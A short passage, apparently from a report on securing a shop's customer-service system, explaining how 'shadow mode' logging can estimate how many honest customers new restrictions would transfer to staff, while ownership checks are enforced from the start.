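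None of these studies measured how many extra conversations a shop would have to transfer to staff. The shop can estimate this with what Zhu and Wang call shadow mode, in which the system records what a new rule would have blocked without blocking it. Employees can then read a sample of those conversations to see how many came from honest customers. Shadow mode provides no protection, so the shop should use it only for additional restrictions and enforce the ownership checks from the first day.
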